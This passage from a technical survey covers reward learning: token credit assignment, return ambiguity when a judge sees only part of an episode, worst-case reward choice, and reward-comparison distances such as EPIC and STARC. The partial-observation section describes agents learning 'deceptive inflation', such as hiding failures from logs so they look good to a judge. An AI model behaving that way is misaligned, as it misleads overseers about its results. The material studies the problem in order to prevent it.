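Other methods use one of these definitions explicitly. *SAEPO* (2026) defines a token's contribution as the change in the policy's probability of reaching a correct answer. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) scores a step by how much a reward model's score changes over that step.

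A change in the chance of success has a clear meaning, but it doesn't measure whether a step is correct. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving a problem. If it chooses a valid but difficult method, its chance might fall to 30%, a loss of 0.5. If it instead makes an arithmetic slip that it usually notices later, its chance might fall only to 72%, a loss of 0.08.

Token scores may not measure even this change well. Gao and colleagues took 2,500 possible next tokens in partly finished maths answers, let the model complete the answer after each one, and compared the score change with the result. The correlation was only 0.0226, although the score of the whole prefix somewhat predicted success. This is weak evidence against the token scores, because a single right or wrong answer is a very noisy measure. If tokens typically changed the chance of success by 5 percentage points, even perfect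 scores would have a correlation of only about 0.1. But the result doesn't support reading the scores as credit, and Gao and colleagues describe them as a local training signal that doesn't estimate the long-run return.

Log-ratios can also exaggerate differences between models on rare tokens. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a billion and the other gives it one in a trillion, the log-ratio is 6.9, although both models would almost never write it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) therefore multiplies the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. The model's uncertainty isn't a simple substitute for the log-ratio. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) notes that a model can be very uncertain about a choice of style that hardly affects whether the answer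 is right.

Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, argues that a claim about a token's credit should specify what the token is compared with and how the answer continues afterwards. A researcher can then test the claim by returning to the same state, trying each option many times and comparing the average results. Zhang treats process reward models and log-ratios as substitutes for this experiment until someone has checked them against it.

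Returning to the same state is fairly easy for plain text but harder for a model that uses tools, because its text may not record everything that affects the result. In Zhang's example, a hidden coin determines whether an agent takes action 1 or action 0, and the agent succeeds every time. Perhaps action 0 would have failed whenever the agent took action 1, or action 1 would have failed whenever it took action 0. If only the first is true, taking action 1 instead of action 0 raises the average chance of success from 50% to 100%. If only the second is true, it lowers the chance from 100% to 50%. The records are identical in both cases, so no one can tell from them whether action 1 helped or harmed.

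## When the judge sees only part of what happened

The judges in the previous sections saw every step of the episodes they compared, but someone who supervises an AI agent may see only a video, a log or a final answer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The judges sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they approved of the wrong behaviour.

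When the judge sees only part of what happened, the data can leave the returns uncertain by more than a constant. This return ambiguity is more serious than uncertainty about shaping, because reward functions that fit the same data can then have different optimal policies.

### From observations to choices

Lang and colleagues describe the judge's view with a belief matrix B. It has one row for each observation, meaning whatever the judge may see of an episode, and one column for each possible episode. The entry B(e|o) is the probability that the judge gives to episode e after seeing observation o, so each row adds up to 1. Multiplying B by the list of returns G gives the return that the judge expects after each observation:

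(BG)(o) = Σ_e B(e|o) G(e)

The judge then makes a Boltzmann comparison of these expected returns:

P(o preferred to o') = σ(β((BG)(o) - (BG)(o')))

The judge's beliefs can be any probabilities, accurate or not. If the judge sees everything, each row of B gives probability 1 to the true episode, and the model reduces to the earlier one, in which the judge compares whole episodes.

Suppose an agent has three actions, each leading straight to its own terminal state, so there are three possible episodes, x, y and z. Episodes x and y look the same to the judge, who thinks they are equally likely. Episode z looks different.

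| Observation | Belief in x | Belief in y | Belief in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| second | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the returns of x, y and z are 4, 0 and 1, the judge expects a return of 2 after the first observation and 1 after the second. With β = 1, the judge prefers the first observation 73% of the time. If the returns are 0, 4 and 1, the expected returns are still 2 and 1, so the judge makes the same choices.

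The best policy is to choose x in the first case and y in the second. If the first case is true and the learner settles on the second, the agent will choose y and receive 0 instead of 4, a regret of 4. Even z, which looks worse to the judge, would have returned 1.

### What the choices leave open

The two lists of returns differ by (-4, 4, 0), which averages to 0 under the judge's beliefs after each observation. Theorem 5.2 of Lang and colleagues generalises this. If the learner knows B and β, the choice probabilities determine the returns up to an added constant and any change that lies in both the kernel of B and the image of the return map. The kernel consists of the changes to returns that average to 0 under the beliefs in every row of B, and the image consists of the lists of returns that some reward function can produce.

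To prove this, suppose that G and G' give the same choice probabilities. As with fully observed episodes, these probabilities fix the differences between expected returns, so BG' and BG differ by the same constant c for every observation. Each row of B adds up to 1, so averaging a constant leaves it unchanged, and

B(G' - G - c) = 0

The change G' - G - c is therefore in the kernel of B. It is also in the image of the return map, because G and G' both come from reward functions and k-initial shaping can produce the constant. Conversely, adding a constant and any change in both the kernel and the image to G shifts every expected return by the same amount, so the judge's choices stay the same.

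Zero-initial shaping adds nothing to this intersection, because the return map sends it to zero before the judge's beliefs are applied. The theorem counts the constant from k-initial shaping separately, because B does not send a nonzero constant to zero. A potential whose value differs between start states can appear in the intersection if the judge can't tell where an episode began, but it doesn't change the order of policies.

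In the example, the returns that fit are (2 + d, 2 - d, 1) for any number d, plus a constant. The learner can't determine whether x or y is better, but it can determine the expected return of choosing between them with a coin toss. That return is 2 whatever d is, because the coin toss mixes the two episodes in the same proportions as the judge's beliefs.

### When other episodes fill the gap

Return ambiguity can disappear even when some episodes look the same to the judge. Suppose the agent goes left or right to reach a state C, then goes up or down, and the episode ends. The judge can identify each of the two episodes that go right, but can't tell apart the two that go left and thinks they are equally likely.

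| Episode | True return | Return the judge expects |
|---|---|---|
| left, then up | 3 | 2 |
| left, then down | 1 | 2 |
| right, then up | 5 | 5 |
| right, then down | 3 | 3 |

Raising the return of the first episode by d and lowering that of the second by d would not change the judge's choices. But the last two rows show that going up from C is worth 2 more than going down. The rewards for those steps don't depend on how the agent reached C, so the first two returns must also differ by 2. Since they average 2, they must be 3 and 1. No reward function can produce the change unless d is zero, so the ambiguity is zero.

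If the judge also couldn't tell up from down after going right, the ambiguity would return. If the judge considered up and down equally likely in both cases, raising both "up" returns by d and lowering both "down" returns by d would not change the judge's feedback.

The time an agent spends out of sight can also help identify the reward function. In an example by Lang and colleagues, two states look the same, but the judge's beliefs about which one the agent is in depend on how long it stays there. Suppose the judge gives the first state a probability of 0.8 after a one-step stay and 0.5 after a two-step stay. Adding a to the reward of the first state and b to that of the second leaves the judge's feedback unchanged only if 0.8a + 0.2b = 0 and 0.5a + 0.5b = 0, which requires both a and b to be 0.

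### Outcomes that leave the same log

A learner may not account for the judge's limited view. If a given episode always produces the same observation, this learner treats the return the judge expects as the true return. Training then favours behaviour that looks good to the judge.

For any policy, the expected return as it appears to the judge is

J_obs = J + E⁺ - E⁻

where J is the true expected return, E⁺ is the average amount by which the judge overestimates episodes and E⁻ is the average amount by which the judge underestimates them. Suppose a policy looks better than the truly optimal one but is actually worse. Its value of E⁺ - E⁻ must then be higher. Compared with the optimal policy, the judge must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation. In the second, which they call overjustification, the agent gives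 up some true return to make a better impression.

They tested whether modelling the judge's limited view helps, using two toy software-installation tasks in which different outcomes leave the same log. Each task had two settings. The table shows how far the learned policy's true expected return fell below the optimal policy's, calculated from the paper's rewards and probabilities.

| Outcomes with the same log | Judge's belief in the first outcome | Loss if the learner ignores the limited view | Loss if it models the limited view |
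|---|---|---|---|
| hidden failure, no attempt | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| hidden failure, no attempt | 90% | 3.5 | 0 |
| success, no attempt | 90% | 2 | 0 |
| success, no attempt | 10% | 0.5 | 0 |

Modelling the judge's limited view led to the optimal policy in three of the four settings, while ignoring it never did. In the third setting, the judge was so confident of success that a learner that ignored the limited view made no attempt. In the fourth, the judge was so sceptical that this learner gave up some reward to prove it had succeeded.

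Remaining ambiguity explains the failure in the first setting. There, two ways of succeeding also leave the same log, although one method would report a failure and the other would hide it. The judge's choices reveal only the average value of the two successes. The true expected return is 3.5 for the method that reports failures and 3 for the one that hides them. If the judge thinks the two methods are equally likely after a success, the learner can subtract 2 from the value of succeeding with the reporting method and add 2 to the value of succeeding with the hiding method without changing the judge's choices. Attempts succeed half the time, so the learned expected returns become 2.5 for reporting failures and 4 for hiding them.

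The second setting has the same kind of ambiguity, but the learner found the optimal policy anyway. Lang and colleagues attribute this to luck. Within each setting, ten training runs produced the same policy, so the luck probably lies in which reward function the training method tends to find among those that fit the data. The last two settings have no return ambiguity, because the lookalike episodes share steps with episodes that the judge recognises.

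These tests are very favorable because the simulated judge followed the model perfectly and the learner knew the judge's beliefs and exact choice probabilities. Even then, modelling the judge's limited view can do harm if ambiguity remains. If the true returns of x, y and z are 0, 0 and 1, a learner that ignores the limited view infers these returns and correctly chooses z. A learner that models it may instead infer 3, -3 and 1, which fit equally well, and choose x.

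### If the assumed beliefs are slightly wrong

Suppose two episodes have returns of -1 and 2, and the judge gets only a noisy observation of each. After either observation, the judge assigns probability 2/3 to the episode it suggests and 1/3 to the other, so the expected returns are 0 and 1. There is no return ambiguity, even though the judge is never sure what happened. The noise multiplies the gap between the returns by 2 × 2/3 - 1 = 1/3, so a learner that knows the judge's beliefs can recover the true gap of 3. In practice, the learner can only estimate those beliefs.

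If the learner assumes a probability that is 0.01 too high, it infers a gap of 2.83 instead of 3. But suppose the judge can barely distinguish the episodes and gives the suggested one a probability of only 0.51. The gap in expected returns is then 0.06. With the same error of 0.01, the learner infers a gap of 0.06/0.04 = 1.5, half the true value.

Theorem 5.4 of Lang and colleagues gives a bound for such errors, provided that there is no return ambiguity and the error in B is small enough. If G' is the inferred list of returns, then

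‖G' - G‖ ≤ ρ ‖G‖ XY(12XY² + 1)

Here ‖G‖ is the length of the list G, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The number ρ is an upper bound on the length we can get by applying the error in B to a list of length 1. Y is the greatest length we can get by applying B to a possible list of returns of length 1. X is 1 divided by the square of the smallest such length, so X is large when some differences between returns barely affect what the judge expects.

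The theorem guarantees that the error in the returns goes to zero as the assumed beliefs approach the true ones. The loss from training on those returns then also goes to zero, by the earlier 2ε bound.

The bound can be very loose, though. For the judge with a probability of 2/3, Y is 1 and X is 9. An error of 0.01 in each belief gives ρ = 0.02, so the bound on the error in the returns is about 44, while the actual error is 0.12. A sharper bound, which applies when B is square and invertible, is 0.8. No bound of this kind exists for the original example with x, y and z, because the kernel of B allows arbitrarily large errors even if the learner knows B exactly.

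### Beliefs about features

Few people form probabilities over whole episodes, and the number of possible episodes is usually enormous. Lang and Forré therefore assume that the judge thinks in terms of features, such as whether the agent finished its task. The return of an episode is a weighted sum of its feature strengths, and the weights are the rewards R_f that the judge attaches to the features:

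G(e) = Σ_f λ_f(e) R_f

The judge's score for an observation uses the same rewards, but with the strengths ε_f(o) that the judge believes to be present:

score(o) = Σ_f ε_f(o) R_f

The belief-matrix model is the special case in which every possible step is a feature. Each feature's true strength is the step's discounted count in the episode, and its believed strength is the average of that count under the judge's beliefs.

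The return ambiguity is the set of changes in the returns that come from changing the feature rewards in ways that leave every score unchanged. If none of these ways changes any return, Lang and Forré call the model complete. The model is guaranteed to be complete if the true feature strengths of every episode are a weighted sum of the feature strengths the judge believes in after different observations.

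Features can resolve the ambiguity between x and y. Suppose only two features matter, the share of the task that the agent completes and whether it deletes files:

| | Task completed | Files deleted |
|---|---|---|
| true features of x | 1 | 0 |
| true features of y | 1 | 1 |
| true features of z | 0.25 | 0 |
| believed after the first observation | 1 | 0.5 |
| believed after the second observation | 0.25 | 0 |

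The judge gives the observations scores of 2 and 1. The second score implies that completing the task is worth 1/0.25 = 4, and the first then implies that deleting files is worth (2 - 4)/0.5 = -4. The returns of x, y and z must therefore be 4, 0 and 1, which rules out the alternative of 0, 4 and 1.

Like other assumptions about the form of the reward, this one can make the learner confidently wrong if the judge cares about something the two features don't capture. The main theory also assumes that the judge can report the scores directly. If the learner had only comparisons, it could infer that the scores differ by 1 but not what they are. Rewards of 0 for completing the task and 2 for deleting files would then also fit, and they make y the best choice.

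A learner that uses such a model needs the features, their true strengths in each episode and the strengths the judge believes they have, along with any restrictions it uses to narrow the possible rewards. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify a real person's features exactly, so they relax this requirement. A model "covers" the true one if it can represent every combination of returns and scores that the true one allows. If a covering model is also complete, the learner can use it instead and still infer the correct returns.

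This allows the learner to include more features than the judge uses, as long as a linear translation connects the two sets and is consistent with the judge's beliefs. But each extra feature adds an unknown reward that the learner has to determine from the scores. Lang and Forré propose using the internal representations of large pretrained models as the features. Their work is theoretical, and they offer this as a preliminary idea for later experiments.

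### Choosing for the worst case

If ambiguity remains, a learner can still choose sensibly among the possibilities. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most algorithms pick an arbitrary reward function that fits the data and then treat it as the true one. They propose considering all the reward functions that fit and making the choice whose largest possible loss is smallest:

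choose u to minimise max L(R, u) over every R that fits the data

L(R, u) is the loss from choosing u if R is the true reward function. For policy optimisation, u is a policy and L is its regret. The method also gives the largest possible loss, which shows whether the data are good enough for the intended use.

In the example with x, y and z, the regret of every policy could be arbitrarily large, because d could be any number. The learner therefore needs a limit on the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli assume that each reward lies between 0 and 1. If the learner knows that all three returns lie between 0 and 4, then d lies between -2 and 2, which gives these results:

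| Policy | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|
| always x | 4 |
| always y | 4 |
| always z | 3 |
| x or y with equal probability | 2 |

The coin toss is the robust choice. It halves the largest possible regret compared with trusting an arbitrary reward function, but it can't remove the ambiguity. If a regret of 2 is too high, the learner needs more data, such as a clearer view of x.

The guarantee holds only if the true reward function is among those considered. If the learner has the wrong model of the judge's beliefs, it may exclude the true reward function, and the actual loss can exceed the reported maximum.

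The calculation is also difficult in general. The paper's algorithm, Rob-ReL, only estimates how much better one policy is than another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in expected return, m and M, that fit the data and outputs their midpoint, (m + M)/2, so the error is at most (M - m)/2. The theoretical guarantees for finite data require some reward function to satisfy all the constraints from the data by a margin.

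Lazzati and Metelli illustrate this with a simulated driver who attaches different values to three kinds of object on a road. They generated six pieces of feedback, consisting of demonstrations and comparisons, and asked how much the driver preferred always steering right to always steering left. The true difference was 0.39, but differences from -0.62 to 1.02 fitted the feedback, so it didn't even determine which policy the driver preferred. Rob-ReL estimated the difference as 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82, while an arbitrary reward function that fitted the feedback could have been wrong by 1.64.

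## When two learned rewards are compared

A developer may want to know how similar two reward functions are, for example after running two algorithms on the same task or testing one on a task whose true rewards are known. Subtracting one function from the other step by step gives a misleading answer. In the small environment, the original and shaped rewards differ by up to 10 on a single step, although they rank every policy the same way. Increasing the original reward for going right by 1, from 1 to 2, changes only one step but makes going right the better choice.

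The L2 distance (the square root of the sum of squared differences) is about 15 in the first case and 1 in the second. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that this distance can be tiny even between functions that rank policies in opposite orders. For example, multiplying all the rewards by 0.001 gives a function that is very close to its own negative by this measure.

Another option is to train a policy on the learned function and watch what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, object that this takes a lot of computation and that a bad result may come from the training rather than the learned function. A good result can also mislead. Suppose a user likes state x best, then y, then z, but the learned function ranks z above y. The trained agent goes to x. If x later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to z, although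 the user prefers y.

### One representative for each class

Comparing reward functions directly works better if we first replace each one with a representative of its class, the set of all functions that differ from it only by potential shaping. The replacement rule, called canonicalisation, must give the same result for every member of the class.

The simplest rule uses any fixed policy. Calculate that policy's value function V under R, and then replace each reward by

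R(s,a,s') - V(s) + γV(s')

For a policy that chooses evenly between left and right, V is 1.4 at s0, 2 at A and 0 at B under the original rewards. Under the shaped rewards, the corresponding values are 1.4, 12 and -5.

| Step | From the original rewards | From the shaped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| s0 to A | 0 - 1.4 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.4 | -9 - 1.4 + 0.9 × 12 = 0.4 |
| s0 to B | 1 - 1.4 + 0.9 × 0 = -0.4 | 5.5 - 1.4 - 0.9 × 5 = -0.4 |
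| A to T | 2 - 2 = 0 | 12 - 12 = 0 |
| B to T | 0 - 0 = 0 | -5 + 5 = 0 |

The rule is potential shaping with V as the potential, so the result stays in the class. That result is the same for every member of the class because shaping with Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s), which cancels the shaping terms. Averaged over next states, the new reward for each action is its advantage under the fixed policy.

This rule also discards the value of the start state. The 3-initial shaped rewards from earlier (-3, -2, 2 and 0) also become 0.4, -0.4, 0 and 0, although their exact returns differ from the original's. To keep this information, we can use V as the potential everywhere except at start states, where the potential stays 0. The original and shaped rewards then both become 1.8, 1, 0 and 0, while the 3-initial ones become -1.2, -2, 0 and 0.

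### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), was as far as they knew the first way to evaluate reward functions numerically without training a policy. Its rule needs no value function. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving s by a random action to a random next state, whether or not that step is possible. EPIC replaces each reward by

R(s,a,s') + γm(s') - m(s) - γE[m(S)]

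where the last average is over random states S. Here m does the job of V but looks only one step ahead. Shaping lowers m(s) by Φ(s), apart from a constant, and the last term removes that constant.

EPIC then samples steps from a chosen "coverage distribution" and calculates the correlation ρ between the two sets of replaced rewards. The distance is √((1 - ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Positive scaling doesn't change the correlation, so doubling every reward leaves the distance the same.

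Since the formula contains no transition probabilities, EPIC can compare rewards without knowing where an agent will use them. But m(s) depends on steps that never occur, such as a jump directly from s0 to T, and return data contain no information about them. Suppose the original and shaped reward functions both assign 0 to every impossible step. If both actions are available everywhere and all states and actions are equally likely, the EPIC distance over the four possible steps is 0.18. The distance would be 0 if the shaped function included the shaping terms on impossible steps too.

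*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) similarly objects that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where they are inaccurate. Its own distance, DARD, averages over next states the environment allows. Skalse and colleagues reply that rewards on impossible steps can still affect DARD, and that DARD's rule can move a reward function out of its original class.

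Someone with return data might prefer to compare two rewards by correlating their returns over whole episodes. This works if every episode starts in the same state, because shaping then changes all returns equally. Gleave and colleagues warn that with several start states, shaping can give a distance based on this correlation almost any value. If we shape two unrelated reward functions with a potential of 1,000 at one start state and -1,000 at another, the start state explains nearly all the variation in both sets of returns, and the functions look almost identical.

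In their main experiment, Gleave and colleagues learned rewards from simulated data in a maze task from Fu and colleagues, then trained new policies on those rewards in the same maze and in a version with the wall moved. In the table, "expert data" means that the coverage distribution came from an expert's behaviour, and "mixed data" means it also included random behaviour.

| Reward function | EPIC distance from the truth, expert data | EPIC distance from the truth, mixed data | True return, same maze | True return, changed maze |
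|---|---|---|---|---|
| true rewards | 0.00 | 0.00 | -5.2 | -6.6 |
| fitted to reward labels | 0.03 | 0.03 | -5.5 | -6.3 |
| fitted to comparisons | 0.10 | 0.06 | -5.6 | -5.0 |
| Fu and colleagues' method, state only | 0.52 | 0.40 | -27.3 | -22.7 |
| Fu and colleagues' method, state and action | 0.93 | 0.89 | -30.7 | -29.0 |
| "mirage" | 0.00 | 0.40 | -30.4 | -29.1 |

With mixed data, a small distance predicted a good policy in both mazes. The state-only rewards did much worse than Fu and colleagues had reported. The policies that their method trained alongside the rewards did well in the original maze, with returns of about -5, so the rewards were probably reasonable only on the steps those policies took.

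Gleave and colleagues designed the "mirage" reward to make the distance misleading. It equals the true reward function except near one out-of-the-way state, where it gives more reward than the goal does. The expert almost never goes there, so expert data don't reveal the error. Any method that treats a reward function as a black box has this weakness, since it can only find errors on the steps it examines.

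They also proved that if π_A and π_B are optimal under R_A and R_B, following π_B instead of π_A loses at most

16K × ‖R_A‖ × EPIC distance / (1 - γ)

in return under R_A. Here ‖R_A‖ is the typical size of the rewards (their root mean square over the coverage distribution), and K limits how much more often the two policies take any step than it appears in that distribution. The loss goes to zero with the distance, but K can be huge. For a 10 by 10 grid with four actions and uniform coverage, the general limit on K is 100² × 4 = 40,000. With a discount of 0.9, the bound is then 6.4 million times the typical reward times the distance.

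EPIC is also used in training. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) uses it in an optimisation objective and reports no known earlier use of this kind. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) uses it to regularise learned rewards. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) studies direct reward comparison when transitions are sparse, and again treats invariance to shaping as crucial.

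### STARC

Skalse and colleagues wanted a distance that is small exactly when little can go wrong. Their STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distances apply to a fixed environment and have three steps:

1. Replace each reward function by a representative, using a rule that removes both potential shaping and successor redistribution. The value rule above does this if we average its result over next states.
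2. Divide the result by its size, which removes positive scaling.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

Suppose we measure both size and distance with the L2 norm. In the small environment, the original and shaped rewards both become 0.71, -0.71, 0 and 0, so the distance between them is 0. Raising the reward for going right to 2 gives -0.71, 0.71, 0 and 0, which is 2 away from the original, the maximum distance. The step-by-step comparison ranked these two changes in the opposite order.

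By the policy-order theorem, the distance is 0 exactly when two functions rank all policies alike. Skalse and colleagues also proved bounds for distances above 0. Suppose training moves an agent from policy π1 to a policy π2 that the learned function R2 rates at least as highly. The loss in true return is at most

U × (range of true returns) × d(R1, R2)

where the range is the gap between the best and worst policies' expected returns, and the constant U doesn't depend on the rewards. There is also a constant L above 0 such that some move of this kind loses at least L × range × distance. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss relative to the range. Any two distances with both properties always agree to within constant factors.

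In the earlier example, an agent chooses once between three actions with true rewards of 3, 2 and 0. For each of three learned reward functions, the table shows the STARC distance from the true reward, using an even choice among the actions as the fixed policy, and the largest possible loss.

| Learned rewards | STARC distance | Largest loss as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 4, 0 | 0 | 0% |
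| 3, 1, 0 | 0.38 | 33% |
| 3, 0, 2 | 1.31 | 89% |

All three functions have the correct optimal action, but an agent trained on the last one might start by choosing the first action two-thirds of the time and the second action otherwise, and end up always choosing the third action. The learned function gives both policies an expected return of 2, while the true return falls from 2.67 to 0.

Measuring losses relative to the range can exaggerate small losses. If left returned 1.8 and right 1.79, a learned reward function that favored right would be at the maximum distance, although following it would lose only 0.01.

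Skalse and colleagues criticise EPIC for comparing losses with the size of the rewards instead of the range of returns across policies. With a potential of 1,000 at A, some rewards in the small environment are close to 1,000 in size, but policies' returns still differ by at most 0.8. They prove that EPIC gives no upper bound on loss relative to this range in any environment. It gives no lower bound either, since two reward functions can be a positive EPIC distance apart and still rank policies the same way under all transition probabilities.

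Gleave and colleagues had acknowledged that EPIC lacks a lower bound, and argued that no distance can have one in every environment. In their example, the next state is random whatever the agent does, so all policies have the same return. STARC avoids this problem by using the environment's transition probabilities, so its result may not hold if those probabilities change. A developer who learns rewards in a simulator should calculate the distance with the transitions of the real building.

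Skalse and colleagues tested 223 distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The value rule's distance correlated with regret at 0.86, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. Changing the norms lowered the correlation for EPIC's rule to 0.05.

Estimates in large environments are less reliable. In a simulated robot-arm task, the distance between the true rewards and a shaped version of them should have been 0, but sampling noise raised the estimate to 0.90. The estimates for a function with a second target, a random function and the negated rewards were 1.26, 1.38 and 1.71. The estimates rank the functions correctly, but a developer who saw only the 0.90 estimate could easily conclude that the learned rewards were wrong.

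### Shaping as a gradient

*Calculus on MDPs* offers a different representative, based on an analogy with physics. The energy needed to climb a hill against gravity depends only on the starting and ending heights, and the total shaping term of a clip likewise depends only on its first state, last state and length. The paper therefore treats the shaping term γΦ(s') - Φ(s) as the gradient of Φ, and the return as an integral along a trajectory. Its theorem on when shaping is the only safe addition comes from the same framework.

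Physicists face a similar ambiguity when several potentials describe the same forces, and they often resolve it by imposing an extra condition. The paper does this with the divergence, which compares the rewards leaving a state with those entering it:

div R(s) = (sum of rewards on steps out of s) - γ × (sum of rewards on steps into s)

The full definition also gives each state and step a weight. Every class contains exactly one reward function whose divergence is zero at every state. This function has the smallest weighted sum of squared rewards in its class. Finding it requires solving a system of linear equations with one unknown potential per state.

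Suppose we keep the potential at 0 in s0 and T, as for exact returns, and require zero divergence at A and B. The reward from A to T must then be 0.9 times the reward for going left. The left episode has a return of 1.8, so the reward for going left is 1.8/(1 + 0.81) = 0.99, and the reward from A to T is 0.90. For the right episode, the same calculation gives 0.55 and 0.50. These conditions divide each return between the two steps, with slightly more on the first.

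Unlike EPIC's rule, this rule uses only possible steps, but its weights are also a choice. For example, a very large weight on the step from A to T would move almost all of the left episode's reward onto the first step.

### Reading a learned reward

All these distances need a second reward function for comparison. If nobody knows the true rewards, a developer can still plot the learned ones and look for mistakes, but shaping makes this difficult. In the small environment, a plot of the shaped rewards shows a penalty of 9 for going left, so a reader would probably suspect an error there, even though going left is the correct choice.

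Attribution methods have the same problem. A saliency map shows which inputs most affect a function's output. If a potential depends on a room's brightness, the map may highlight brightness on every step into or out of the room. The map is accurate, but brightness has no effect on the return of an episode that starts and ends elsewhere.

In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) propose rewriting the learned rewards before plotting them. Their method represents the potential as a table or a neural network and adjusts it to make the shaped rewards as simple as possible. One measure of simplicity is the average absolute reward, which favors functions that are zero almost everywhere. Another is the average change in reward from one step to the next, which favors smooth functions.

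The first test used a 10 by 10 grid where only the goal gave a reward. Shaping based on the distance to the goal, or on random numbers, made the plot hard to read, and rewriting the reward recovered something close to the original. Rewriting also worked when the original rewards marked out a diagonal path.

In the grid, rewards learned from simulated comparisons and demonstrations remained hard to read even after rewriting. Jenner and Gleave conclude that the algorithms had not learned shaped versions of the true rewards. Rewriting is therefore a useful test, because complexity that no potential can remove may be a real error. In a task where a car must drive out of a valley, rewriting made plots of learned rewards much simpler but left some noise. Jenner and Gleave think this noise probably reflects errors in learning, because the same method recovered simple, noise-free rewards from shaped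 versions of the true ones.

The discarded potential can affect learning, so a simplified plot can still mislead someone predicting what an agent trained on the unsimplified rewards will do.

### A convention or a measurement

Rewriting also can't show where the true rewards were. The table lists four functions with the same returns in the small environment.

| Reward function | Left | Right | A to T | B to T |
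|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| shaped | -9 | 5.5 | 12 | -5 |
| smallest sum of absolute rewards | 1.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| smallest sum of squared rewards | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

In the third row, the rule moved the reward of 2 from the step between A and T to one step earlier, where a reward of 1.8 adds the same amount to the return. This row looks simplest, but a reader might wrongly conclude from it that only the first step matters. Jenner and Gleave's method could find the true reward function in their grid because that function was already simple by their measures. They suggest showing people several simplified versions instead of relying on one.

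*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the choice of representative explicit for demonstrations by an entropy-regularised expert. It requires the average reward in each state, under a chosen reference policy, to equal a chosen number g(s). The economists' anchor action is the special case where the reference policy always takes that action. If g = 0 and the reference policy takes each action equally often, the rewards recovered from the expert who goes left 69% of the time are 0.4, -0.4, 0 and 0, the same as under the value rule.

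Like the choice of anchor, the choice of g doesn't affect comparisons between policies unless the transition probabilities or the discount change. It does matter for interpreting the rewards themselves.

If g comes from measurements, it can supply the missing information. The paper suggests using a second data set that records the immediate outcomes of the expert's actions. In the small environment, these would average 0.31 at s0, 2 at A and 0 at B, so the step from A to T must have a reward of 2 and the step from B to T a reward of 0. The expert's choices show that the left episode is worth 0.8 more than the right one, so the reward for left plus 1.8 must exceed the reward for right by 0.8. The only rewards that also average 0.31 at s0 are the true ones, 0 for left and 1 for right.

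Errors in the measurements carry over into the inferred rewards. If the second data set gave an average of 2.1 at A, the learner would infer rewards of -0.03, 1.06, 2.1 and 0. These fit the expert's choices just as well, so the learner couldn't detect the mistake from the demonstrations.
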